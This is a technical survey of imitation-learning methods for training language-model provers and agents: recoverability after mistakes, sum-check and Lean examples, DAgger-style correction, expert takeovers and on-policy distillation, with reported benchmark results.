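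Working out each reply afresh, which protected thinking models in the running-total task, would also have different effects in different exchanges. A prover that does this can abandon a failed approach in Lean, but in sum-check the verifier would reject a true reply that follows a false one. Before a judge, the prover might contradict itself without explaining why.

None of these experiments inserted a mistake into a defence and then had a verifier continue questioning the model. A direct test could insert one false claim into an otherwise accepted transcript and count how often the model repeats the claim, withdraws it or makes an unrelated mistake. Repeating the test with a true claim of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the claim being false.

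## Can a wrong turn be repaired?

A mistake in a defence can be harmless or ruinous, depending on what the prover can still do afterwards. Imitation learning theory measures this with the *recoverability parameter*, μ. It compares the expert's average reward when continuing from a given point in an exchange with its average reward when one wrong step is inserted at that point before the expert continues. μ is the largest loss that any single wrong step can cause, at any point. If the only reward is the verifier's verdict, μ ranges from 0, where the expert can fully recover from any such mistake, to 1, where at least one mistake turns certain acceptance into certain rejection.

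Foster and colleagues define μ for an environment and an expert together, so it depends on the rules of the exchange as well as the expert's skill. Even a perfect expert can't repair a mistake if the rules leave no way to correct it. When the trained model is in use, no expert takes over after a mistake, so how much harm the mistake does also depends on how well the model continues. DAgger's error bound is proportional to μ, so expert correction has the strongest guarantee where mistakes are easy to repair.

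### A slip that no later reply can undo

In sum-check, the rules alone can make a mistake impossible to repair. The numbers below come from a direct calculation, not from a published study. A prover must show that x₁·x₂ + x₃ adds up to 6 over the eight points where each variable is 0 or 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101.

1. The honest first message is 2X + 2, where X stands for x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 4, which add up to 6.
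2. The prover slips and sends 4X + 1. Its values are 1 and 5, which also add up to 6, so the message passes the first check.
3. The verifier draws a random number r and treats 4r + 1 as the prover's next claim, about the sum that remains when x₁ = r. The true value of that sum is 2r + 2. The two agree only if 2r = 1, which modulo 101 means r = 51.

For any other r, the next claim is false. An expert who takes over and replies truthfully sends 2rX + 1, where X now stands for x₂. Its values at 0 and 1 sum to 2r + 2, but the verifier requires 4r + 1, so it rejects. An honest continuation therefore fails with probability 100/101, and this one mistake loses about 0.99 out of a possible 1.

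Sending a false second formula that fits 4r + 1 hardly does better. Each of the exchange's three draws gives the prover at most a 1 in 101 chance of recovering, so even the best continuation succeeds only about 2.9% of the time.

This limit follows from the soundness of sum-check. After the first draw, the verifier's remaining checks depend only on r and the current claim. They are the same whether the false claim arose from a slip in defending the true total, 6, or from an attempt to defend a false total such as 7. If provers could usually recover from a slip, they could also usually get false totals accepted, which soundness rules out.

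Cryptographers use a related notion called *round-by-round soundness*. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) defines it through a set of "doomed" partial transcripts. Every exchange about a false statement starts out doomed. Whatever the prover sends from a doomed position, the verifier's next random query has at most a small probability of moving the exchange out of the doomed set. The verifier rejects if the exchange is still doomed when it finishes. For sum-check, the limit on that probability is d/q per round, or 1/101 in the example. A position is doomed when the current claim is false, so a prover with a true answer starts in a safe position, and a slip almost always moves it to a doomed one.

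Round-by-round soundness doesn't require every verifier to be so strict with true answers. Holmgren (2019) proves in *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks* that this property is equivalent to soundness against a prover who can return to an earlier point and try again. This suggests a more forgiving sum-check, in which the verifier reports a mismatch, lets the prover withdraw an earlier formula, and then draws a new random number. Each extra draw adds d/q to the bound on the soundness error. Ten withdrawals would raise the bound in the example from about 3% to about 13%, but in a larger number system, with q near 2⁶¹, it would stay below 10⁻¹⁷.

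Bitan and colleagues relax the rules in another way, by having the verifier tolerate small mismatches so that rounding errors don't lead to rejection. But this also lets a cheating prover shrink a large error gradually over many rounds, which is impossible in the exact protocol. The tolerance wouldn't help a prover that wrote 4X + 1 instead of 2X + 2, since that is not a rounding error.

Sum-check has one advantage for imitation. The verifier's queries are random numbers that don't depend on the prover's replies, so a mistake doesn't change the distribution of later queries, and the history drifts from the demonstrations only through the prover's own messages. A compiler's error messages and a judge's follow-up questions do depend on what the model wrote, so in those settings a mistake also changes the responses the model receives.

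### When the rules allow another attempt

A proof assistant reports errors and lets a model submit a new version. *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs* (Gupta, Limperg and Ghai, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to prove in Lean that y = 10 if √(19 + 3y) = 7. The model first submits an outline with three unproved claims: 19 + 3y = 49, 3y = 30 and y = 10. Lean confirms that the outline is valid and lists the three gaps. The model fills them in but cites a theorem that doesn't exist, and Lean returns the error's location and the message "unknown constant". On its third attempt, the model replaces the invented name with a real theorem, `Real.sq_sqrt`, completing the proof. The wrong name is still in the conversation, but Lean checks only the latest version.

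Even so, μ can be 1 in Lean. Suppose the rules allow eight attempts, and an expert who takes over always succeeds on the next one. The expert can then recover from a failure on any of the first seven attempts, but a failure on the eighth lowers the chance of success from 1 to 0. Because μ is a maximum, that one case makes it 1, and mistakes in Lean look as hard to repair as mistakes in sum-check. Developers would learn more from the average drop in the chance of success over the mistakes a model actually makes.

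Software agents can get a similar second chance. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of an agent's history and its working environment at intervals, so the agent can return to an earlier point and resume with information from its previous attempts. This raised success rates across several models and tasks without requiring the agents' individual steps to be more accurate.

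### How much difference does repair make?

Miranda's model with two states, on track and off track, gives a rough idea. Let e be the chance that a prover on track makes a mistake in a given turn, and r the chance that a prover off track repairs its mistake. A prover that starts on track is still on track, or back on it, after t turns with probability

P(t) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)ᵗ.

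The second term soon vanishes, so in a long exchange only the ratio of r to e matters. With an error rate of 2% per turn, the results after 50 turns are:

| Repair rate per turn | On track after 50 turns |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 2% | 56% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 96% |

Which of these figures applies depends on the rules. In Lean, only the final file counts, so a model that repairs 20% of its open mistakes each turn has about a 91% chance of ending on track. In ordinary sum-check, the same model has a 36% chance of success, because the verifier requires every reply to be right.

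*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third state, permanent failure. In its illustrative example, an agent has a 3% chance of making a new error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming permanent. If agents also repair 20% of uncorrected errors per step, about 78% of runs avoid permanent failure through 50 steps, but only 34% do through 200. Raising the repair rate to 60% slows this decline but doesn't stop it, with about 90% of runs avoiding permanent failure through 50 steps and 64% through 200.

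Measured repair rates vary widely. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B on two multi-turn tool-use tests, using a stronger model to identify the errors. The agent eventually recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps, far below the 89% that a repair rate of 20% per turn would fix within ten turns. If the agent had ten turns to recover from each mistake, 18.7% would correspond to a repair rate of about 2% per turn.

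*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for agents that use computers and websites. They recovered from a substantial share of their errors, and the median recovery took two steps, although one took 78. A constant repair rate fits this spread poorly. It seems more likely that agents notice some mistakes almost at once and others very late or never. All of these figures come from agents, so they are weak evidence of how often a prover would repair a flawed argument.

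### Teaching repair by demonstration

Training only on finished proofs can leave a model unable to use a second attempt. Gupta and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised model that solves many Lean problems on its first try. After an error message, it often produced incoherent text instead of valid Lean. This clear case of covariate shift probably arose because the model was trained mainly on single-turn examples.

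They therefore built about 27,000 demonstrations of repair from three sources:

- About 13,000 pair a failed proof by another model, Goedel-Prover-V2, with a correct proof of the same statement.
- About 2,000 start from a faulty outline by that model and continue with a correct one.
- About 12,000 start from a correct proof in which a language model has planted an error.

Each demonstration includes Lean's actual error messages and an explanation of the fix. These demonstrations made up 18% of the examples in the last phase of training, and the rest were correct proofs.

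The model, based on Qwen3-8B, had up to eight attempts at each problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics in Lean. After training on complete proofs alone, it solved 38.9% of the problems and gained little from feedback. Eight independent attempts worked better than eight successive ones. After training on multi-turn proofs and repairs, it solved 50.4%. Some of that gain came from learning to build proofs in stages, but the model also became much better at fixing genuine errors.

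The result rose again, to 58.6%, when the model's input contained only the problem, its latest attempt and Lean's response to that attempt. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the latest attempt contains everything needed to fix it. As in the running-total experiment, the gain could come from the shorter history or from the removal of old mistakes.

### Do planted mistakes resemble the model's own?

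Planting errors is an easy way to produce repair demonstrations, but a model has to repair its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested their Lean repair models only on planted errors. Training raised the share of these errors that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could repair in one try from 1.1% to 27.4%.

The breakdown by type of error is less encouraging. Some errors came from mechanically swapping parts of a proof. Others came from hiding part of a proof and asking DeepSeek-V3 to fill the gap, so they are mistakes that a language model made while trying to be right. The table gives repair rates for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which was already fairly good at Lean:

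| Origin of the error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping proof commands for similar ones | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| Swapping a theorem for a related one | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3's wrong guess at one line | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3's wrong guess at several lines | 19.4% | 20.8% |

Training roughly doubled or tripled the repair rate for mechanical errors and made no real difference to the rest. This may be partly because wrong guesses made up only about a sixth of the training examples. The much weaker Qwen3 model did improve on wrong guesses, from 2.5% to 16.0% for single lines.

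More realistic errors were hard to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model to introduce an interesting error, it kept making the same few superficial changes. They also collected real failures from one prover and gave them to another to repair, but the second prover usually wrote a new proof instead. A real mistake may come from a plan that can't work, and then there is no local fix to demonstrate.

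In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models can learn to correct their own mistakes. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four steps, each with a wrong step, the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They trained the models to produce those words and the correct step, but not the wrong step.

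They took care to make the planted errors realistic. For multiplication, they collected natural errors from models trained only on correct solutions and drew 10,000 planted alternatives for each. At least 95% of the natural errors appeared among the alternatives, word for word. They then showed the trained models partial solutions ending in a mistake:

| | Planted mistakes | Natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|
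| Qwen2.5 recognises the mistake, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 recognises the mistake, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 recognises the mistake, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 corrects the mistake, multiplication | 99% | 40% |

Matching the kinds of error was therefore not enough, probably because planted errors fall on random steps and natural errors fall on steps that are hard for the model. The model can do most random steps correctly, so planted errors are easy to correct. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the error.

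Lean removes part of this difficulty, because the compiler detects the mistake and the model only has to correct it. That may explain why repair demonstrations helped Gupta and colleagues' model even though it had made none of the mistakes in them. But Qwen2.5 corrected only about half of the natural multiplication errors it recognised, so error messages alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues did not compare planted errors with real ones, so their results don't show which kind the model learned more from.

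Two studies from 2024 had already found this problem in answers to mathematics questions. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers without telling it whether they were wrong. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% because the model made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Training on pairs of wrong and right answers prevented most of these harmful changes, but revision then raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. As training continued, the model got better at correcting first answers from its original version but worse at correcting its own new ones. Training changes which mistakes a model makes, so even demonstrations based on its own errors go out of date.

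Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, renewed the demonstrations as the model changed. In each round, the current model attempted a problem several times, and a stronger model or the best of many new samples supplied an improved answer. With Llama 2 7B on grade-school mathematics, they compared a majority vote over five successive attempts with one over five independent attempts:

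| Training | One attempt | Five independent | Five successive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from a stronger model | 27.4% | 42.2% | 34.0% |
| Improvements on the model's own attempts, two rounds | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |

After ordinary training, the model did worse when it saw its earlier attempts than when it started over, but after training on its own attempts, seeing them helped by four percentage points. Most of the rise from 37.3% to 55.0% came from having five attempts, so revision itself helped only a little. Both studies used models that are now far behind the best, and neither involved a verifier that asks questions.

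### Checking a step before it enters the history

A model never has to continue from a mistake if a checker catches the mistake first. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, analyse a system that works as follows:

1. The model proposes a next step.
2. A checker decides whether the step is correct, given the question and the steps accepted so far.
3. An accepted step joins the history. After a rejection, the model proposes again.
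4. If too many proposals fail in a row, the system answers "I don't know".

They assume that after any correct history, the model's next proposal is correct with probability at least α. Without a checker, this guarantees only a probability of αᴸ that all L steps are correct. When α is 98% and there are 50 steps, that is 36%, as in the two-state model. With a perfect checker and one retry per step, the guaranteed probability rises to 98%. Even a model that gets half its steps wrong can finish 20 steps correctly 98% of the time if it has the checker and ten tries at each step, compared with about one time in a million without them.

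This approach suits behaviour cloning well because the model only has to be reliable after correct histories, which are the ones accepted transcripts contain. It doesn't have to be able to recover from errors. But α has to hold at every step, and repeated proposals don't help where a model makes the same mistake each time.

When a checker rejects a correct step, the model usually only has to propose another, but when it accepts a wrong step, the mistake enters the history. If the checker in the 50-step example accepted 10% of wrong steps and the model could retry as often as necessary, the chance of a fully correct sequence would be about 90%. Balcan and colleagues prove that the system's rate of wrong outputs depends only on the checker's wrong acceptances. But a checker that never accepts a wrong step can be much harder to learn. In their worst case with 1,024 candidate checkers, a learner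 that must never accept a wrong step can make 1,023 mistakes before it finds the right checker, while a learner allowed to make both kinds of error makes at most ten.

*Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) describes a system that uses the Lean compiler to test each proof command as a model proposes it and passes any error message to a second model for repair. The system solved up to 32% more theorems than sampling alone with the same number of initial proposals. The first repair attempt accounted for 84% to 96% of the gain, and nearly all of the gain came from fixing shallow errors rather than structural ones such as type mismatches.

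Such a check matters even more in sum-check, because the prover can't take back a message. Before sending 4X + 1, a program on the prover's side could pick a random value for x₁, say 3, and add up x₁·x₂ + x₃ over the four remaining points. The total is 8, but 4X + 1 gives 13, so the program would discard the message and ask for another. The true and false formulas agree only at X = 51, so a single test catches this error with probability 100/101. But the test adds up half of all the points, so it is feasible only for sums small enough for an honest prover to compute directly.

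For arguments in ordinary language, the checker would have to be a learned model, which can itself suffer from covariate shift. Suppose it learns from recordings of an expert checker that never rejects a correct step. The learned checker will sometimes reject one, and the model it checks may respond by proposing a kind of wrong step that never appears in the recordings.

Balcan and colleagues construct a case where this happens. A checker trained on m recordings must either reject a constant share of correct steps or accept wrong ones at a rate of at least order d/m, where d measures the complexity of the class of checkers. If an expert instead labels the steps that come up in the learned checker's own exchanges, the rate of accepting wrong steps falls to order 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. When d is 100, this is roughly a hundredfold reduction for the same number of exchanges.

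## What is gained when an expert corrects the model's own turns?

The learned checker that Balcan and colleagues analysed did better when an expert labelled steps from its own exchanges. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains the prover itself in this way. Each round has three steps:

1. The model and the expert defend answers together, and a random draw before each turn decides which of them takes it. The expert usually takes every turn in the first round, which produces ordinary transcripts, and its share falls towards zero in later rounds.
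2. At every history that comes up, the expert supplies the turn it would take. This label goes into the training set even if the exchange continues with the model's turn.
3. The model retrains on the labels from all rounds so far.

For example, if a model working in Lean cites a theorem that doesn't exist, the faulty file and its error message become part of a training example, and the label is the edit that fixes the citation.

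### The bound and what it says about a single verdict

Imagine that the model takes the first h turns of an exchange and the expert takes the rest. When h is 0, the expert does everything, and when h equals H, the total number of turns, the model does. Raising h by one gives the model one more turn, at a history it has produced itself, and the expert still finishes the exchange. If the model picks the expert's turn, this costs nothing. If it picks another, the cost is at most the recoverability parameter μ, the largest loss from one wrong step when the expert continues afterwards. Adding up the cost of all H changes gives

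expected loss ≤ μ · H · ε,

where ε is the rate at which the model departs from the expert on its own histories, averaged over the turns.

The older cloning bound, R · H · L, has the same form. But L is the rate of departure on the expert's histories, and R assumes that any departure ruins the whole exchange. DAgger can reduce ε directly because it trains on the model's own histories. For a deterministic expert whose policy is in the model class, Foster and colleagues give DAgger an expected loss of order

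μ · H · log|Π| / n

after n exchanges in which the expert labels every turn.

If the verifier only accepts or rejects, R is 1. The older cloning bound is then of order H · log|Π| / n, and DAgger improves on it by the factor μ. The bound for cloning with logarithmic loss is of order log|Π| / n, so DAgger's is lower only if μ is below about 1/H. The table gives the three bounds for 50 turns as multiples of log|Π| / n, ignoring constants:

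| | μ = 1 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older bound | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| DAgger | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sum-check, where μ is about 0.99, belongs in the first column. Lean with a fixed number of attempts also belongs there, because the model cannot recover from failing the last one. In these cases the bound gives no reason to collect corrections.

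These bounds are only upper limits, so they don't imply that DAgger would do 50 times worse. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, show that a version of DAgger can match cloning with logarithmic loss without any assumption about recoverability. The bounds also require the model class to contain the expert's policy. If it doesn't, training on the model's own histories does not by itself remove the dependence on length that Rohatgi and colleagues identified.

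### Paying for each label

In these bounds, n counts exchanges, so an exchange costs the same whether the expert labels one turn or all fifty. Li and Zhang count labelled turns instead. Their method, STAGGER, lets the model complete an exchange, picks one of its turns at random, asks the expert for that label alone, and updates the model before the next exchange. After N labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

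expected loss ≤ μ · H · (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N.

The theorem requires a finite model class, a deterministic expert whose policy is in that class, and the exponential-weights update rule. The cost calculation also leaves out the model's own exchanges.

If every policy in the class is deterministic, the learner keeps a list of the policies that agree with all labels so far and follows one drawn at random at each turn. If a fraction p of the list agrees with the next label, the learner has a 1 − p chance of departing from the expert at that turn, and the label shrinks the list to p times its size. The expert's policy always stays on the list, so the list can shrink by a factor of at most |Π| in total. Since 1 − p is never more than −log p, the chances of departure add up to at most log|Π| over all N labels. On average, ε is therefore at most about log|Π| / N, and multiplying by μ · H gives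 the main term of the theorem.

Let C be the cost of one correction relative to one turn of an ordinary expert transcript. Li and Zhang expect C to be at least 1. The money spent on N corrections could instead pay for C · N / H complete transcripts. With that many transcripts, cloning's bound is of order R · H · log|Π| / (C · N). Correction therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, or 1/μ with a single verdict. H cancels out of this comparison, so correction no longer needs a tiny μ to have the better guarantee in a long exchange.

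For example, suppose exchanges have 50 turns, log|Π| is 20, and a budget buys either 200 expert transcripts or 5,000 corrections, so that C is 2. If we ignore constants, the bound for cloning is 10%. The bound for correction is 1% if μ is 0.05, but 20% if μ is 1.

This saves expert time because the model writes most of each exchange. To demonstrate turn 30, an expert must first write the 29 turns before it. With STAGGER, the model writes those turns, so the expert's time can cover 5,000 questions instead of 200. This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' example in which interaction doesn't help, because that example fixes the number of exchanges.

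This theorem shows no gain for sum-check, because 1/μ is barely above 1. For Lean, a μ of 1 is too pessimistic, because the proof of the bound adds up the actual cost of each departure, and only the last failed attempt has a high cost. Correction could therefore be worthwhile in Lean, even though the theorem can't show it because it uses the worst case.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots in runs of 1,000 steps, counting a label from a correction the same as one from a demonstration. On several of the robots, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The robots' movements are continuous, which the theorem doesn't cover.

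### Transcripts first, corrections second

Correction also has a weakness when the model starts with no training. Li and Zhang illustrate it with an agent that moves along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal. The agent occasionally lands on a safe slope beside the edge. A wrong step there leads to a rest area, where an agent that doesn't know the way out stays until the run ends. The expert knows the way out but never enters the rest area.

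The demonstrations therefore never show a cloned model how to leave the rest area. A model that starts untrained and learns only from corrections keeps falling off the cliff, so the expert rarely labels the later parts of the edge. Li and Zhang prove that, with S states, cloning can still lose a constant share of the reward after a number of transcripts proportional to S. Correction alone can do equally badly after a number of labels proportional to H · S. A combined method learns to stay on the edge from transcripts and to leave the rest area from a few corrections. It matches the expert exactly with only about S/H transcripts, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a constant number of corrections.

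The same division of labour would suit a prover. It can learn from accepted transcripts how to handle turns where a mistake cannot be repaired, and corrections are most useful in repairable situations that the expert never gets into.

### Mixing turns in software agents

The main multi-turn tests of expert correction with language models use software agents, so they apply to provers only by analogy.

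Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to this setting in May 2026. Before each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns declines over training. The teacher labels every turn, whichever model acts. Unlike the original DAgger, the method updates the student on each new batch rather than retraining on all labels so far. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialised in code.

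They compared training methods on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests, using the 466 of its 500 tasks that ran on their system:

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
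| Turn-by-turn mixing (DAgger-style) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task, scored low, but it used only 293 training tasks, against 2,338 for the other methods, so its scores are not a fair measure of reinforcement learning. Turn-by-turn mixing also beat on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own tokens, by 3.9 points with the 4B model and 3.6 with the 8B model.

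With 466 tasks, each score has a sampling error of about two points. Either gap could be partly due to chance, but it is encouraging that the two are so similar. The gains over supervised fine-tuning, 4.4 and 6.4 points, are somewhat more certain.

Li and colleagues also checked whether mixing reduced covariate shift. They let the 4B student work alone and measured how far its token probabilities differed from the teacher's on the histories it reached. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixing, it stayed near 0.10. Supervised fine-tuning had already raised the share of runs that ended in a submitted patch from 52% to 98%. Mixing left that share unchanged, so its benefit came from better patches.

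### Letting the expert finish the run

A single corrected turn doesn't show whether the correction would have led to success. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, gives this as one reason DAgger is awkward for language agents. Another is the compute the expert needs to process a fresh history at every turn.

In December 2025, Lauffer and colleagues had the student start each task and the expert take over at a random turn between 0 and 30, then stay in control until the end. Tests determine whether the completed run succeeded, and the student trains only on the expert's part of successful runs. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it, and the expert then located it and wrote a working patch. The method loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee because only the beginning of each history comes from the student.

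Takeovers improved results over ordinary imitation by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student, trained on 961 takeovers and 961 complete expert runs, resolved 39.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 23 more tasks than when it was trained on 2,000 expert runs. Mixing takeovers with complete expert runs worked better than using either alone, much as in the cliff example.

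To measure drift, Lauffer and colleagues generated 50 runs per model on each of ten problems. They used a text-embedding model to convert the history at each turn into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the distributions of the student's and the expert's histories. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising afterwards, even though the students had trained on the expert's transcripts. Two sets of expert runs stayed close together throughout. This is good evidence of covariate shift, but a student can also drift by taking a different, equally valid approach.

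For the larger model, including the student's own turns in training erased nearly all the gain from training on the expert's turns. The 32B student resolved 31.2% of tasks at the start and 40.0% after training on only the expert's turns in the mixed runs. When training also included the student's turns from the same runs, it resolved 31.8%. The 7B student scored 17% either way on a different version of the benchmark. Training on successful runs that the student had completed alone made the 32B model much worse.

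Some successful runs included unhelpful repetition, such as reading files over and over. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file reads. These made up less than 4% of the sample for the 32B student, but keeping them lowered the student's score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

In a mathematics experiment, training on the student's part as well as the teacher's gave better scores, the opposite of the software result. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut off a 4-billion-parameter student's solutions at random points and had a stronger teacher complete them. Training on both parts left the score on the 2024 AIME at 83.3% and raised the 2025 score from 74.2% to 74.8%. Training on the teacher's part alone lowered the scores to 80.8% and 72.3%. Each competition has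 only 30 problems, so these differences are weak evidence, but they still make it unwise to generalize from the software result.

### On-policy distillation

An expert that is itself a language model can grade the student's text without writing anything. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates a complete run and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. A common version gives each token the score

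log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 90%, the score is about +0.6.

A teacher model can score every token the student writes, rather than giving one score per run. But these scores only rate what the student wrote, whereas a DAgger label supplies what to write instead. Scoring also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

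The *cold-start problem* arises when a weak student goes wrong early in most of its runs. The teacher then mostly grades text from situations where success is already unlikely. Li and colleagues found this disadvantage early in training. After about 3,000 samples, the 4B student solved 13% of a 100-task subset with on-policy distillation and 20% with turn-by-turn mixing. With mixing, the teacher's turns keep early runs on course, so more labels come from situations where good work is still possible.

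### Do tuned demonstrations do just as well?

Some of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation may come from poorly tuned comparisons. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tuned the learning rate separately for each method and used only successful teacher transcripts. Each student learned from three specialised teachers that had started from the same model as it did. One set of teachers covered mathematics, following instructions and database queries, and the other covered three multi-turn agent tasks.

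With Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning recovered 98.2% of the teachers' improvement in the first setting and 99.0% in the second. On-policy distillation recovered 97.9% and 99.3%, differences well within the variation between training runs, but used 14.8 and 23.1 times as many GPU-hours. The GPU-hour figures exclude generating the teachers' transcripts, which is done only once.

Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten supervised fine-tuning by 5.5, 6.6, 34.3 and 6.0 points. With better tuning and training on successful transcripts, the gaps shrank to 0.5, 2.8, 2.8 and 0.1 points. The learning rate alone could change supervised fine-tuning's validation score by up to 11.3 points, and the best rate for supervised fine-tuning was about five times that for on-policy distillation.

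The main experiment favours demonstrations because teachers that share the student's starting point probably write text that is easy for the student to imitate. Using larger teachers did not give on-policy distillation the advantage on the trained tasks, however. When a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned the agent tasks from 8-billion-parameter teachers, supervised fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the teachers' improvement and on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But supervised fine-tuning lowered average scores on other tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation.

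Demonstrations can also reduce covariate shift without any on-policy data. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, trained students on the teacher's text, using a mixture of the token the teacher wrote and the teacher's full set of token probabilities as the target. Adding the written token made students imitate the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but this loss was smaller than the reduction in the extra error on their own text. The mixture outperformed on-policy methods with about a tenth of the training compute.

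Their explanation is that some tokens have to be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation, while others allow several good choices. Training on the token the teacher wrote makes risky alternatives less likely where exactness matters. That should help with sum-check, where almost every token of a formula has to be exact. However, their tests covered reasoning, coding and open-ended text, and none of them involved a verifier asking questions.

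Xie and colleagues did not test turn-by-turn mixing or takeovers, so their results don't directly refute the gains from those methods. But a gain of four to six points over supervised fine-tuning is smaller than the effect that changing the learning rate can have. A developer should therefore tune behavior cloning carefully before concluding that expert correction is worth the extra work.

### What should the expert say after an indefensible turn?

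In DAgger, the expert labels every history, which assumes that the expert always has a turn worth copying. In sum-check, the expert has no such turn after the model sends a wrong formula, because an honest reply almost always leads to rejection and copying a false reply would teach the model to fabricate formulas. Labels are therefore useful only up to and including the first wrong turn.

Until the model's first slip, its history is identical to one an honest prover would have produced, so cloning already covers it. Having an expert take over after a slip also adds little, because the verifier would reject nearly every exchange that contained one, and filtering would remove those exchanges. The developer can still use corrections to find which questions the model gets wrong and collect more transcripts for those.

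A judge leaves the expert with more choices. Suppose a model correctly argues that a bridge can carry a certain truck, but misstates the bridge's load limit, and the judge asks about that figure. The expert could supply any of three labels:

- *Continue*: defend the wrong figure.
- *Retract*: withdraw it, give the right one and show that the conclusion still holds.
- *Concede*: admit that the answer no longer has adequate support.

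Retraction is the best label here, because the answer is true and the expert can support it. If the correct figure showed that the bridge was too weak, an honest expert would concede. But an expert who cares only about getting the original answer accepted would never concede, and might continue if the judge seemed unlikely to notice. Before collecting any labels, the developer has to decide which kind of expert the model should imitate.

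This choice also changes μ, which depends on how the expert continues after a mistake. An expert loses little if it retracts the error and goes on to win acceptance, but if it concedes a true answer after any slip, it loses everything and μ is 1, even when the judge would have allowed a repair.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, tested a form of retraction in mathematical reasoning. They found that the teacher's own predictions shift further from normal as it reads more of a student's text, so asking it to continue from a flawed argument can produce poor guidance. Their method, called MOTAB, works as follows:

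1. The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each step.
2. If a step falls below a threshold, the method looks back for the sharpest drop in likelihood. The threshold is lower where the teacher sees several plausible ways to continue.
3. The teacher writes a new continuation from just before that drop, without seeing the flawed part.
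4. The training example joins the student's flawed text, a word such as "However" and the teacher's continuation.

The student thus learns to recover from its own mistakes, while the teacher works only from text without errors. On the 2024 AIME, a 4-billion-parameter student got 34.2% of single attempts right with the full method, 30.8% without backtracking and 32.1% when training left out the flawed text. On MATH-500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the figures were 85.6%, 82.8% and 83.6%. The differences are small, but backtracking and training on the flawed text both seem to help.

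MOTAB's teacher never sees the error, so its continuation can't explain what was wrong. This limits MOTAB as a model for answering a judge. If a prover just wrote "However" and gave a different figure, the judge would have to work out which earlier claims still stood.

### The missing comparison for proofs

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of cloning, expert correction and reinforcement learning, either for provers that answer a verifier's questions or for multi-turn work in Lean. Qu and colleagues came fairly close in 2024 by having a stronger model improve a small model's own attempts at grade-school mathematics. The Lean repair models of Wang and colleagues learned from planted errors, so the histories they trained on did not come from their own attempts.

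*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares other ways of training a Lean prover that has already learned from demonstrations. GRPO brought only marginal gains, which the paper attributes to the verdict on each proof carrying only one bit of information. The paper favors having a teacher write complete proofs of altered theorem statements. These proofs provide more detailed training data, but they show the teacher's histories rather than the student's.

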